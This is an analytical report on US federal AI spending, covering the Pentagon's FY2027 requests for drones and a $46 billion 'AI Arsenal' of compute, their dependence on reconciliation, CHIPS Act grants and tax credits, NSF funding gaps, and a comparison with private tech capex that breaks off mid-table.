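For FY2027 the Pentagon requested more than $110 billion for drones, AI and the networks that connect them. Most of this would buy machines and buildings. The request includes $46 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned computers, which could be large enough to train frontier models. Nearly 90% of the requested money depends on a bill that Congress has not passed. By comparison, DARPA spends roughly $300 million a year on AI research.

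### Drones

For FY2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, which it listed as a separate category for the first time. About $12 billion was for unmanned aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles, including $9.4 billion for aircraft. Another $1.2 billion was for software to make different kinds of drones work together, and $200 million was for other AI and automation. The total is therefore a poor measure of AI spending. Some of it would buy vehicles that people steer by remote control, which may need no AI. The NITRD crosscut, which counts only research, put the Pentagon's AI request for the same year at $636 million.

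Most of the drone money requested for FY2027 would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small office that tests companies' drones and the software that coordinates them. It took over Replicator, a Biden-era plan to buy thousands of cheap drones, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. The group received $225.9 million in FY2026, and the Pentagon has requested $54.6 billion for FY2027, about 240 times as much. That appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

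All but $1 billion of the request is for an initiative called Drone Dominance. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides it as follows:

| Part | $ billion | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 16.9 | Drones for use in the air, on land, at sea and underwater |
| Defense against drones | 14.4 | Interceptors and other protection for more than 250 sites |
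| Logistics | 13.5 | Leased sites and thousands of container platforms |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | Software that lets drones work as a group |
| People | 4.3 | Operators, planners and exercises |

Collaborative autonomy is the part most clearly about AI. Today one person may have to steer each drone. With the new software, an operator could tell ten drones to search a valley, and they would divide the area among themselves and cover the gap if the enemy shot one down. The $4.5 billion for this work is more than the $4.2 billion that all federal agencies together counted as AI research in FY2025. But this work applies AI to one kind of task, and improving at it would not bring AI much closer to doing unrelated work, such as a lawyer's job.

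The Pentagon put the entire $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance, including the containers and the leases, in its research and development budget. That is equal to 28% of all federal R&D in FY2025. If Congress approved it, reported federal research spending would rise by a historic amount, but much of the increase would be equipment purchases. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who oversees the Pentagon's force planning, told reporters that the group will buy new capabilities in small steps instead of buying one design forever. This is a sensible reason to use research money, but counting these purchases as R&D makes the total a poor measure of how much research is being done.

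The $54.6 billion for the group, which includes defenses against drones, is easy to confuse with the $54.0 billion the Pentagon reports for all its autonomous and remotely operated systems, in the group and elsewhere. The Pentagon separately reports $20.6 billion for all its defenses against drones, which added to the $54.0 billion gives the roughly $75 billion in Bloomberg Government's headline. The $54.0 billion is the most comparable figure to the $13.4 billion requested for FY2026, so the request for autonomous systems roughly quadrupled.

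### What is in the $58.5 billion for AI?

The Pentagon's main AI figure for FY2027 is $58.5 billion, which also covers Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a long-running effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the military services. These are its parts, from the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026):

| Part | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal | 46.0 | 79% |
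| Putting AI into military systems and office work | 6.8 | 12% |
| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network | 2.3 | 4% |
| Research and development on AI | 2.2 | 4% |
| Not itemized | 1.2 | 2% |

Like the $6.8 billion line, Maven applies AI to military work. It combines data from many sources to help commanders make decisions, such as which targets to strike.

The $2.2 billion for research is the part most likely to make AI more capable. The Pentagon describes it as "leading-edge" work on technical approaches and capabilities "for military and business purposes", which could include both new training methods and payroll software. NITRD counted only $855 million of AI research at the Pentagon in FY2025. The $2.2 billion probably includes development work that NITRD leaves out, though the Pentagon may instead want to expand its research a great deal.

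### How the computing figures fit together

Press reports have given the cost of the Pentagon's new AI computers as $46 billion, nearly $30 billion and $4.2 billion. These look like rival estimates, but the two smaller figures are parts of the largest one. The Department of War lists three budget lines:

| Who would get the money | Type of money | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary | Procurement | 29.5 |
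| Defense Information Systems Agency | Procurement | 4.2 |
| Defense Information Systems Agency | Operations and maintenance | 12.3 |
| Total | | 46.0 |

DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* covers only the Office of the Secretary's line. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs the Pentagon's global networks, and its procurement line is only 9% of the programme's total. Defence Blog, a military news site, treats that line as the whole programme.

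Two other figures are higher because they include unrelated items. The account that contains the $29.5 billion has $30.5 billion in reconciliation money because the Pentagon also wants $1 billion there for an investment fund. Federal Budget IQ's *DISA’s Expanding Budget* gives DISA's operations request as $12.4 billion instead of $12.3 billion, a difference that matches the $85 million the agency would spend on repairing its buildings.

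The Pentagon calls the arsenal a "multi-year" investment but does not say how many years. All $46 billion is in the FY2027 request. The 2025 reconciliation act gave the Pentagon about four years, until September 2029, to commit the money it provided. If a new act allowed the same amount of time, the arsenal would cost around $11.5 billion a year on average.

It is also unclear who would pay for the arsenal after that. AI chips go out of date within a few years, and data centers need staff and electricity for as long as they run. The Pentagon's regular plan for the account with the $29.5 billion totals $1.2 billion for FY2028 to FY2031, and that has to cover everything else in the account too. DISA or the military services could pay the running costs from their own budgets, but the account that would buy the chips has no money set aside yet to replace them.

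### What the arsenal would contain

The Department of War's *Defense-Wide Justification Book Volume 1 of 2* (2026) contains the fullest description of the $29.5 billion. The Pentagon would build hardened data centers at several sites and fill them with an "initial fleet" of advanced GPUs and AI supercomputers. The buildings would meet the security standard for the most sensitive intelligence, which requires protection against both eavesdropping and intruders.

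The money for DISA would support these machines and extend the system. According to Federal Budget IQ, DISA plans to buy "infrastructure needed to support the systems unique to AI technologies" and fix gaps in existing facilities.

The finished arsenal would have three tiers. Large, secure data centers would form the core. Regional centers in the United States and abroad would sit alongside the combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations in areas such as the Pacific. Troops in the field would have small computers in containers, which could keep working if the enemy cut their connection to the rest of the network. The Pentagon would also pay for facilities that contractors own and operate, and rent extra commercial capacity when demand surges.

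The Pentagon argues that this would be cheaper than the current system, in which its offices buy their own GPU clusters as needed. Suppose ten offices each own 100 GPUs and use them 30% of the time. Together they use an average of 300 of their 1,000 GPUs, so a shared pool of perhaps 500 could do the same work and still handle busy periods. This is a good argument for sharing computers, but it does not explain why the Pentagon needs $46 billion worth of them.

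The Intelligence Community would also use the arsenal. One Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the arsenal would support the growth of AI throughout the federal government. With so many possible users, the computers' main purpose is unclear.

The plan also looks unfinished. The justification book lists the $29.5 billion item as "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal Strategy Development", an odd name for a construction project of that size. The book does not give the number of chips or sites, the electricity supply or a schedule. Neither procurement line had funding in FY2025 or FY2026.

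### Would the Pentagon train frontier models?

The arsenal could serve three purposes, which would reveal different aims. The Pentagon could train its own frontier model from scratch, which would require an enormous amount of compute and a team that knows how to use it. It could adapt a finished model, for example by training it a little more on intelligence reports. Or it could run companies' models without modifying them. Only the first would put the Pentagon in competition with OpenAI and Google.

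The Department of War mentions AI training only once in its overview of the reconciliation request, where it says regional computing centers would "support a strategic training core and operations collocated with Combatant Commands". "Training" here probably means training AI rather than soldiers, because the passage is about GPUs. The layout also fits this reading, since training works best with many chips in one place, while running models works better close to the users.

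The phrase still does not specify which models the Pentagon would train. The military could use a training core to build a small model that recognizes ships in radar images, or to adapt a commercial chatbot to its own procedures. The justification for the $29.5 billion does not refer to models or training.

The evidence that the Pentagon plans to run commercial models is much clearer. In the overview book, the Department of War describes GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff "the latest American commercial models", and plans to obtain new models from the top American AI companies as they are released. It wants to give troops "the best the private sector has to offer". It calls this field "Applied Artificial Intelligence". GovCIO Media's *FY27 Budget Maps Out Plans for Federal IT Modernization* quotes a commitment elsewhere in the budget to "ensure broad adoption throughout the armed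 forces".

The Pentagon very likely also plans to adapt models. The $6.8 billion line covers both commercial AI and AI the Pentagon has developed itself. Another $500 million would go to "Pace Setting Projects", which are meant to speed up the use of AI in cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance. The Pentagon says these projects should help it build up models, data, computers, policies and skilled staff.

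The arsenal's size is the best argument that it could be for something more ambitious. If each GPU costs $60,000, including its share of the network, power equipment and an ordinary building, and security requirements double the price, $29.5 billion would buy about 246,000 GPUs. If these matched the GPUs planned for the Energy Department's Solstice, they could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in about a day, and one fifty times larger in less than two months. Splitting the GPUs between sites would slow training, but half of them in one place could still finish the larger run in under four months.

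Answering office workers' questions would need only a small part of this. Suppose 3 million people each ask a chatbot 50 questions a day:

1. If each question and answer take 2,000 tokens, the total is 3 × 10¹¹ tokens a day.
2. Running a model takes about two calculations per active parameter for each token. For a large model that uses 200 billion parameters at a time, that comes to 1.2 × 10²³ calculations a day.
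3. A GPU of the Solstice type that achieves 10% of its top speed can perform about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ calculations a day.
4. The chatbot would therefore need about 6,300 GPUs, or fewer than 20,000 if demand triples at busy times.

But the Pentagon has many other uses for AI. An agent that spends hours planning a supply route or looking for flaws in software can use hundreds of times as many tokens as a short chat. Analyzing video from thousands of drones could take even more. The Pentagon could use the arsenal all day for this kind of work without training any large models. The arsenal's size therefore shows that the Pentagon could train a frontier model, but it is weak evidence that the Pentagon intends to.

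A frontier model also needs researchers, training data and a decision to build it. The Pentagon has not publicly requested money for a team to build a general-purpose model, although the description of the $2.2 billion research line is broad enough to include one. The White House's June 2026 directive on AI in national security is more about using AI than inventing it. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) lists the directive's four pillars as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

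The Pentagon probably wants the arsenal mainly to run and adapt companies' models, and to train specialized models of its own. This conclusion is less certain than the same one about NSF's computers, which are too small for anything else. If Congress paid for the arsenal, the government would own enough chips to train a frontier model, and a later Secretary could decide to train one without requesting more chips.

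### A request that depends on reconciliation

The whole arsenal and almost all of the money for drones would come from the $350 billion that the Pentagon wants through reconciliation.

| FY2027 request | Regular budget, $ billion | Reconciliation, $ billion | Reconciliation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous warfare group | 1.0 | 53.6 | 98% |
| AI and joint command systems | Up to 12.5 | At least 46.0 | At least 79% |
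| AI Arsenal alone | 0 | 46.0 | 100% |
| Whole Pentagon | 1,100.0 | 350.0 | 24% |

The share for AI and joint command systems could be higher, because the reconciliation request has another $2.9 billion for AI. A classified item called "AI-Enabled Deterrence" accounts for $2.4 billion of this, and the Pace Setting Projects account for the rest. It is unclear whether the Pentagon already counted this money in the $58.5 billion.

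Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, gave Breaking Defense three reasons for using reconciliation. The Pentagon has more freedom over when to commit the money, some of the increases are meant to be one-time, and the technology in programmes such as the drone group is changing quickly. Hurst was not talking specifically about the arsenal, but his reasons partly apply to it. Building a data center is a one-time expense, and a buyer might want to wait for a better chip. But running one costs money every year, and more than a quarter of the arsenal request is for operations and maintenance.

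Using reconciliation also makes the request weaker evidence that the arsenal is a priority, because the Pentagon did not have to cut ships or aircraft to make room for it. Its regular request grew by 28% at the same time, so officials could ask for more of nearly everything. But they also requested munitions and missile defense through reconciliation, and they clearly consider those important, so putting the arsenal there does not mean they saw it as optional.

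Congress has not passed the bill. In April, Breaking Defense said another reconciliation bill had dim prospects because Democrats might win control of one chamber in the November elections. By July, top Republican appropriators had also voiced doubts about the plan, Lackey writes. The Senate Appropriations Committee still treated the $350 billion as a request when it released its defense draft on 16 November.

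The White House has also requested extra money for defense, but little of it appears to be for AI. In June it sent Congress an $87.6 billion emergency request, mainly because of the war with Iran. According to Lackey, the item closest to AI is $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no further detail, and the request includes no money specifically for AI software. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, and acknowledges that the company would benefit from such funding.

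### What the House and Senate would provide

Federal Budget IQ reports that the House Appropriations Committee fully funded DISA's regular request for FY2027. That request contains no money for the arsenal. The Appropriations Committee writes the annual defense spending bill, but the committees that write defense authorizations are in charge of the reconciliation money. Federal Budget IQ warns that requesting money for an important capability outside the regular process "dramatically increases the risk" that Congress approves little or none of it.

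The Senate committee has gone further than the House committee did for DISA, by moving some of the reconciliation request into the regular budget. Its draft includes an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, as part of $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them. If this is on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, the group would get about $4 billion. That is 7% of what the Pentagon requested for it, but almost 18 times what it received in FY2026.

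The arsenal's prospects in the Senate are worse. Most of the nearly $69 billion that the Senate Appropriations Committee moved into regular funding is for other things: $40.6 billion for long-term munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense project, $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter and $3 billion for the drone group. These total $58.7 billion. If the amounts do not overlap and all came from the reconciliation request, only about $10 billion is left. Even if all of that went to the arsenal, it would cover less than a quarter of the $46 billion.

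The Senate Appropriations Committee objects to one-time funding in general, not to AI. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that companies will invest in new factories and research only if they can expect steady orders. It also notes that almost a year after the 2025 reconciliation act passed, the Pentagon had committed just 50% of its money from the act. If Congress funded the arsenal with one-time money, much of it might therefore go unused in FY2027, and a large project with no finished plan could be even slower to commit its funds.

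The Pentagon is currently running on stopgap funding, which gives the autonomous warfare group about $226 million a year, its FY2026 rate. The arsenal had no FY2026 money, and the stopgap rules generally forbid new projects, so the Pentagon cannot start building it under the regular budget. For FY2027, Congress will most likely give the autonomous warfare group a few billion dollars and provide only a small part of the arsenal money or none of it. Congress could still change this with a reconciliation bill or a late addition to the regular bill, but there is no sign in either committee's draft that legislators plan to spend $46 billion on AI computers this year.

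### Buying from the frontier companies

The Pentagon is already buying AI from the companies that build frontier models. In June 2025 it signed an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. In July it announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, each with the same ceiling. The four agreements could total $800 million, less than 2% of the arsenal request.

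A ceiling is the most the Pentagon can spend under an agreement, and it can spend far less. When it signed with OpenAI, it committed $1,999,998, or 1% of the ceiling. The July announcement gave no committed amounts for the other three companies. If the Pentagon committed the same amount to each company, its initial commitment was about $8 million, or 1% of the combined ceiling reported in headlines.

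The Pentagon ordered prototypes. It asked OpenAI to show how frontier AI could help with combat and office work, and expected the project to finish by July 2026. It said the four companies would develop "agentic" workflows. An agent might, for instance, read maintenance records, identify parts that are running low and draft an order for more.

These agreements are best understood as purchases. The companies adapt their existing models to military tasks and, as with Genesis, keep control of those models. A company can spend its Pentagon profits on research, as it can with profits from any customer. But if a frontier training run costs $1 billion, the first payment to OpenAI would cover 0.2% of one, and even the ceiling would cover only a fifth.

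The Pentagon has since expanded its use of commercial AI well beyond these prototypes. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini, and it later added other companies' models. Its spending on these models is a poor measure of how much it uses them, because AI companies have given the government very large discounts. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's access to their models for $1.

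Cheap access does not cover all AI software. Military commands usually pay for planning and decision tools from their operations and maintenance budgets, so the tools compete with exercises, repairs and flying hours. Lackey reports that the Iran war has drained these budgets and that the Navy has already cut training exercises and flight hours. A commander who buys AI software under these conditions gives up something important for it. That makes the purchase better evidence of a priority than a request for new money, although it shows only a wish to use AI.

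The agreement with Anthropic led to a dispute over how the military could use its model, Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California blocked these measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation. OpenAI, meanwhile, agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

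Owning more computers would not have settled this dispute. The Pentagon calls the arsenal "sovereign" because the government would control the hardware, but the company that trains a model can still set conditions on its use. The Pentagon could avoid those conditions by running models that anyone can download, which are usually less capable than the best commercial ones. It could also train its own frontier model. The dispute gives it a reason to do so, but it has not publicly asked Congress for the money.

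## How much of the CHIPS Act money serves AI?

The Pentagon's AI Arsenal would need a huge number of advanced AI chips, most of which come from factories in Taiwan. In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act to bring more chipmaking to the United States. Much of the money has gone to companies that make AI processors or the memory those processors need, but their factories also make chips for phones, laptops and servers. AI's share of the factory grants is between 13% and 84%, depending on the assumptions, and may be around a third.

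### Four kinds of support

The Act has four main parts, which are easy to confuse because only two of them have a fixed sum of money.

| Part | Amount | Paid out |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and loans for factories | $39 billion appropriated | $13.1 billion in grants by April 2026 |
| Chip research | $11 billion appropriated | $0.5 billion by mid-2026 |
| Investment tax credit | No fixed sum; estimated in 2022 at $24.3 billion over five years | $2.2 billion in FY2025, and an estimated $3.7 billion in FY2026 |
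| Science agencies | About $102 billion authorized | Nothing without later appropriations |

The spending figures for factories and research come from *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Federal Budget IQ's *CHIPS and Science Act* gives a total of $52.7 billion for chips, which includes $2.7 billion in smaller funds for defense, worker training and international cooperation. The $102 billion figure comes from Lewis-Burke Associates' *Congress Passes CHIPS+Science Legislation* (2022).

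The Commerce Department, which runs the factory programme, had awarded $31.7 billion in grants and $6.8 billion in loans by July 2026. It has paid out much less because it usually reimburses companies only after they reach a milestone, such as installing equipment. Another $3.5 billion of the $39 billion is for the Secure Enclave, which will make advanced chips for the military and intelligence agencies. FY2026 was the last year for which the Act provided factory money, so any more would require a new law.

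### What the largest factories make

An AI computer needs a processor, such as a GPU, and very fast memory. The fastest kind, high-bandwidth memory, is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor. A packaging plant joins the two. Processors are a type of logic chip, and the most advanced logic and memory chips are called leading-edge.

Four companies received 84% of the grants and loans awarded by July 2025, according to GAO's *Information on Projects Funded to Strengthen U.S. Supply Chain* (2025). These are their awards for factories, excluding worker training:

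| Factories | Award, $ billion | Main products or planned products |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | 11.5, including 5.0 in loans | Processors for AI, phones and computers |
| Intel, Arizona, Ohio and Oregon | 7.3 | Processors for laptops and servers |
| Intel, New Mexico | 0.5 | Advanced packaging |
| Micron, Idaho and New York | 6.1 | Leading-edge memory for AI and other computers |
| Micron, Virginia | 0.3 | Memory for cars, industry and defense |
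| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 4.3 | Leading-edge processors |
| Samsung, Austin, Texas | 0.4 | Chips for cars, aircraft and defense |

TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips that other companies design, has the strongest link to AI. Its first Arizona factory makes processors for Apple's phones, and in October 2025 it produced its first wafer of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. TSMC has brought forward mass production at its second factory from 2028 to 2027. An executive cited "AI-related demand from our customers", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

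Samsung's Taylor site shows how hard it is to separate AI from other uses. In 2025 Tesla agreed to buy $16.5 billion of chips from Samsung, including the AI6 processor. Tesla wants to use AI6 to run cars and humanoid robots, and possibly to train models in data centers. The same chip could therefore count as a car part or as AI computing equipment.

Micron's leading-edge memory can go into AI systems, but also into ordinary servers and laptops. Micron's first New York factory won't open until 2030, two years later than planned. Intel mostly makes general-purpose processors, although it agreed in September 2025 to make products that work with NVIDIA's AI systems. It has delayed its Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030 and warned that it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers.

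Two of the smaller awards are explicitly for AI. SK hynix received $458 million in grants and a $500 million loan, mostly for an Indiana plant to package AI memory. Amkor received $407 million, mostly for an Arizona plant to package chips for AI and other high-performance computing. Other awards have little to do with AI. Texas Instruments received $1.6 billion to make chips used mainly in cars and industrial equipment, and BAE Systems received $36 million for military chips.

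### A low and a high estimate

The table below divides the $31.7 billion in grants by factory, in millions of dollars. It leaves out loans because companies have to repay them.

| Factories | Grants | AI share, low | AI share, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | 6,500 | 1,625 | 6,500 |
| Intel, all six projects | 7,800 | 0 | 7,800 |
| Samsung, Taylor | 4,300 | 0 | 4,300 |
| Micron, Idaho and New York | 6,100 | 1,525 | 6,100 |
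| Amkor and SK hynix packaging | 850 | 850 | 850 |
| GlobalFoundries data-center technology | 955 | 0 | 955 |
| Everything else | 5,198 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 31,703 | 4,000 (13%) | 26,505 (84%) |

The low estimate assumes that TSMC and Micron use a quarter of these factories for AI, that Intel and Samsung use none of theirs, and that the two AI packaging plants work only on AI. The high estimate counts every leading-edge factory entirely as AI, plus up to $955 million that the Commerce Department let GlobalFoundries reallocate in October 2026. Semiconductor Today's *GlobalFoundries’ CHIPS Program award amended to support $5bn investment* reports that this money will support products for communications networks and data centers, including silicon photonics, which uses light to move data.

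Neither estimate is very realistic. If TSMC, Micron, Samsung and GlobalFoundries use half of this capacity for AI and Intel uses a fifth, AI's share is $11.3 billion, or 36%. That is only a guess, since companies can switch production as demand changes.

Intel accounts for an even larger share of the money already paid. It had received $7.9 billion of the $13.1 billion paid by April 2026, so AI's share of payments depends mostly on how one classifies Intel.

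### The tax credit could cost more than the grants

Any eligible company that builds or equips a chip factory in the United States can claim the investment tax credit. Commerce officials do not choose the recipients, and the rate is the same for AI processors and car chips. The Act set the credit at 25% of eligible costs. The 2025 reconciliation act raised it to 35% for property that enters service after 2025, provided construction starts by the end of 2026.

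A company that spends $10 billion on eligible buildings and machines therefore gets $3.5 billion instead of $2.5 billion. OMB explains that the company can treat the credit as tax it has already paid, so if it owes less than the credit, it can receive the difference in cash. By comparison, the median award from the factory programme covered 14.2% of a project's expected cost.

The U.S. Treasury's *Mandatory Outlays for the 2027 President's Budget* shows payments of $2.2 billion in FY2025, rising to an estimated $3.7 billion in FY2026 and $4.7 billion in FY2027. These figures exclude the tax that companies avoid paying, so the full cost is higher.

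A congressional estimate published by Punchbowl News put the cost of a smaller increase, apparently to 30%, at $8.6 billion over ten years. If the cost grew in proportion, the increase to 35% would cost about $17 billion. Adding this to the original $24.3 billion gives roughly $41 billion, compared with $31.7 billion in grants. The comparison is rough because the two estimates cover different periods.

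The cost could be much higher. The Congressional Research Service says TSMC and Micron have expanded their plans so much that their awards now cover less than 4% of their investment. Their grants of $6.6 billion and $6.4 billion therefore imply that they plan to invest at least $325 billion in total. If half of that qualifies for the 35% tax credit, the two companies alone would get about $57 billion. They may not build everything they have announced, and some construction may start after the deadline.

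In March 2025 President Trump urged Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act and use the remaining money for debt reduction or other purposes. Four months later he signed the bill that raised the tax credit. This suggests he objected more to the grants than to subsidizing chip factories. A president who wanted to steer money towards AI chips in particular would have had more reason to keep the grants, because officials can choose who gets them.

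### Intel's grant becomes a federal shareholding

In August 2025 the administration converted its support for Intel into a 9.9% stake, then worth $8.9 billion. Intel agreed to issue the shares in return for $5.7 billion in unpaid factory grants and $3.2 billion from the Secure Enclave program. It had already received about $2.2 billion in grants.

The deal also replaced the original award's requirement that Intel reach milestones at six projects. Intel now only had to spend $7.865 billion on eligible costs, which it had already done. The Commerce Department treated all six projects as complete and stopped requiring reports on the old milestones, even though the Ohio factory was years from opening. The grant is therefore weaker evidence that officials want any particular factory or kind of chip.

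The government seems to want Intel to keep making chips. It can buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business. Intel's chief financial officer said the conversion of its grants into a government stake was intended to discourage such a sale.

By 15 July 2026 the government's shares were worth $44.6 billion. The paper gain of $35.7 billion is more than the total grants the factory programme has awarded. The government would have to sell shares to turn that gain into cash, and nothing about the stake requires the money to be spent on AI.

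Other companies have since given the government equity. For example, USA Rare Earth gave $277 million in equity in exchange for a grant of the same size for mining and magnet production. Officials now consider how much equity a company offers when they decide the size of its award.

### Where the research money went

The Act's $11 billion for chip research is separate from DARPA's electronics programs. The Biden administration awarded $7.4 billion of it to Natcast, a nonprofit, to run a national research center with shared laboratories. In August 2025 the Commerce Department canceled the award, arguing that officials had set up Natcast illegally. Including two smaller cancellations, the department withdrew $7.8 billion. By mid-2026 it had spent $506.8 million, about 5% of the $11 billion, mostly on NIST's own research.

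In September 2025 the department invited new proposals, especially in AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. Quantum computing has received the most money so far. *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached* (Hsiao, 2026) reports final awards to five companies. Two more awards followed in November, worth up to $100 million for Atom Computing (*Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing*, NIST, 2026) and $38 million for Diraq (*Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq*, NIST, 2026).

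Together with the awards GAO lists and the power-chip awards in Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026), the new final awards total at least $2.2 billion:

| Purpose | Up to, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing | 913 | 41% |
| Power and silicon-carbide chips | 639 | 29% |
| Using AI to develop materials | 500 | 23% |
| A light source for chipmaking machines | 150 | 7% |

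The $500 million award went to SandboxAQ, which will use AI to look for new chemicals, magnets, catalysts and battery technologies, according to *SandboxAQ Wins $500M CHIPS Award for Semiconductor R&D* (Jamison, 2026). The award is larger than DARPA's annual AI budget, but it funds the use of AI in materials science and is not meant to make AI more general.

More money for AI hardware may follow. *Commerce Department Signs $874M in CHIPS Act R&D Incentives* (Jamison, 2026) describes letters of intent for research on chips for AI, photonics and advanced computing. GlobalFoundries could receive $300 million of this for silicon photonics in AI data centers, according to *GlobalFoundries lands US$300M CHIPS backing for AI silicon photonics* (Li, 2026). Faster links between processors would help companies train larger models, and would also help anyone else who runs a large computer.

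### The science money that never came

The Act also authorized a large expansion of NSF, but Congress has provided far less each year. In billions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Authorized for NSF | Appropriated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2023 | 11.90 | 9.87 | 2.03 |
| FY2024 | 15.65 | 9.06 | 6.59 |
| FY2025 | 16.71 | 9.06 | 7.65 |
| FY2026 | 17.83 | 8.75 | 9.08 |
| Total | 62.09 | 36.74 | 25.35 |

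NSF has received 41% less than the Act authorized. If 11% of the shortfall had gone to AI, the share in NSF's FY2025 plan, AI researchers would have received about $2.8 billion more over the four years. The Act authorizes $18.9 billion for FY2027, but even the Senate committee's draft provides less than half of that.

The shortfall was visible by November 2022. The House and Senate bills for FY2023 were 15% and 11% below the Act's combined targets for NSF, NIST and the Energy Department's Office of Science, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Congress May Miss CHIPS And Science Research Targets by Billions This December* (2022). The shortfall was also predictable, since Congress had fallen short of similar targets set in 2007 and 2010, as Physics Today's *CHIPS and Science Act heads to Biden’s desk* points out. Science groups had unsuccessfully asked for a guaranteed $10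 billion "down payment" in the Act.

Legislators guaranteed money for chip factories but left science funding to be decided each year. Because both were in the same law, this is fairly strong evidence that the factories mattered more to them. It also fits poorly with a government plan to develop AGI, which would need new methods as well as chips.

### Supply security, jobs and AI leadership

The Act directs the Commerce Department to give priority to projects that fill gaps in the domestic supply chain and provide a secure supply of chips for national security, manufacturing, critical infrastructure and "technology leadership". AI leadership could fall under "technology leadership", but the Act became law three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the main worry was supply. The US share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from about 37% in 1990 to 10% in 2022, when the country made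 no leading-edge logic chips at commercial scale. A shortage that began in 2020 had also disrupted carmakers and other industries.

Officials signed the first awards two years later, when the demand for AI chips was obvious. Their documents mention AI and data centers among other critical industries, but the officials gave the most weight to economic and national security, and they deliberately spread the money across the supply chain. Besides leading-edge factories, they funded analog chips, glass, vacuum pumps and solar cells for spacecraft, which they would have had little reason to do if they cared only about AI.

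The focus on leading-edge chips is harder to interpret. The Commerce Department expects its projects to raise the American share of leading-edge logic production from zero to 20% by 2030. That would help AI companies, but it would also protect the supply of advanced chips for phones, laptops and weapons if a war or an earthquake stopped production in Taiwan.

Supply security explains the spending better than jobs do, because chip factories are an expensive way to create jobs. Officials considered jobs when deciding on larger awards, and one company's projects may create more than 14,000 over two decades. But only $296 million, about 1% of the grants awarded by July 2025, was for training workers.

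### Would a government seeking AGI do anything differently?

A government trying to build AGI would want American chip factories, but so would one worried about a blockade of Taiwan. The subsidies are therefore weak evidence of an AGI aim. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the government is seeking AGI, and a 90% chance that it would subsidize chip factories if it were, compared with 80% if it were not. Learning about the subsidies should multiply the odds of an AGI aim by 90/80, or 1.125, which raises the probability to only about 11%.

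Even if 84% of the CHIPS Act grants supported AI chips, the grants would be weak evidence of the government's aims for artificial general intelligence. Factory owners would sell the chips to whoever paid, and the government does not decide what most buyers do with them.

A few companies agreed, as a term of their awards, to give the Pentagon priority access to critical technologies, so officials know how to reserve some of a factory's output. None of the terms GAO describes reserves GPUs for a government laboratory that trains general-purpose models. Such a term would make the subsidy much better evidence of an AGI aim.

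The schedule of the funded projects also fits the goal of securing the chip supply better than a race to AGI. Companies expect to finish some of the projects as late as 2033, and the government could get chips for a training run much sooner by buying them from Taiwan.

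## How does federal AI spending compare with private investment?

The biggest buyers of AI chips, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta, expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets. That is about 174 times the $4.2 billion that federal agencies counted as AI research in FY2025, but the ratio is a poor measure because it compares research with construction. Depending on the figures used, federal spending is between 0.2% and 78% of private spending.

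### What the largest companies are building

Spending on long-lived assets is called capital expenditure, or capex. The totals below are in billions of dollars.

| Company | 2025 | July–September 2026 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 128 | 78.7 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 91.4 | 51.4 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 118 | 45.2 | 170 |
| Meta | 72.2 | 34.9 | 135–145 |
| These four | About 410 | 210 | 720–740 |
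| Oracle | 21 (year to May 2025) | 28.5 (June–August) | 90–95 (year to May 2027) |

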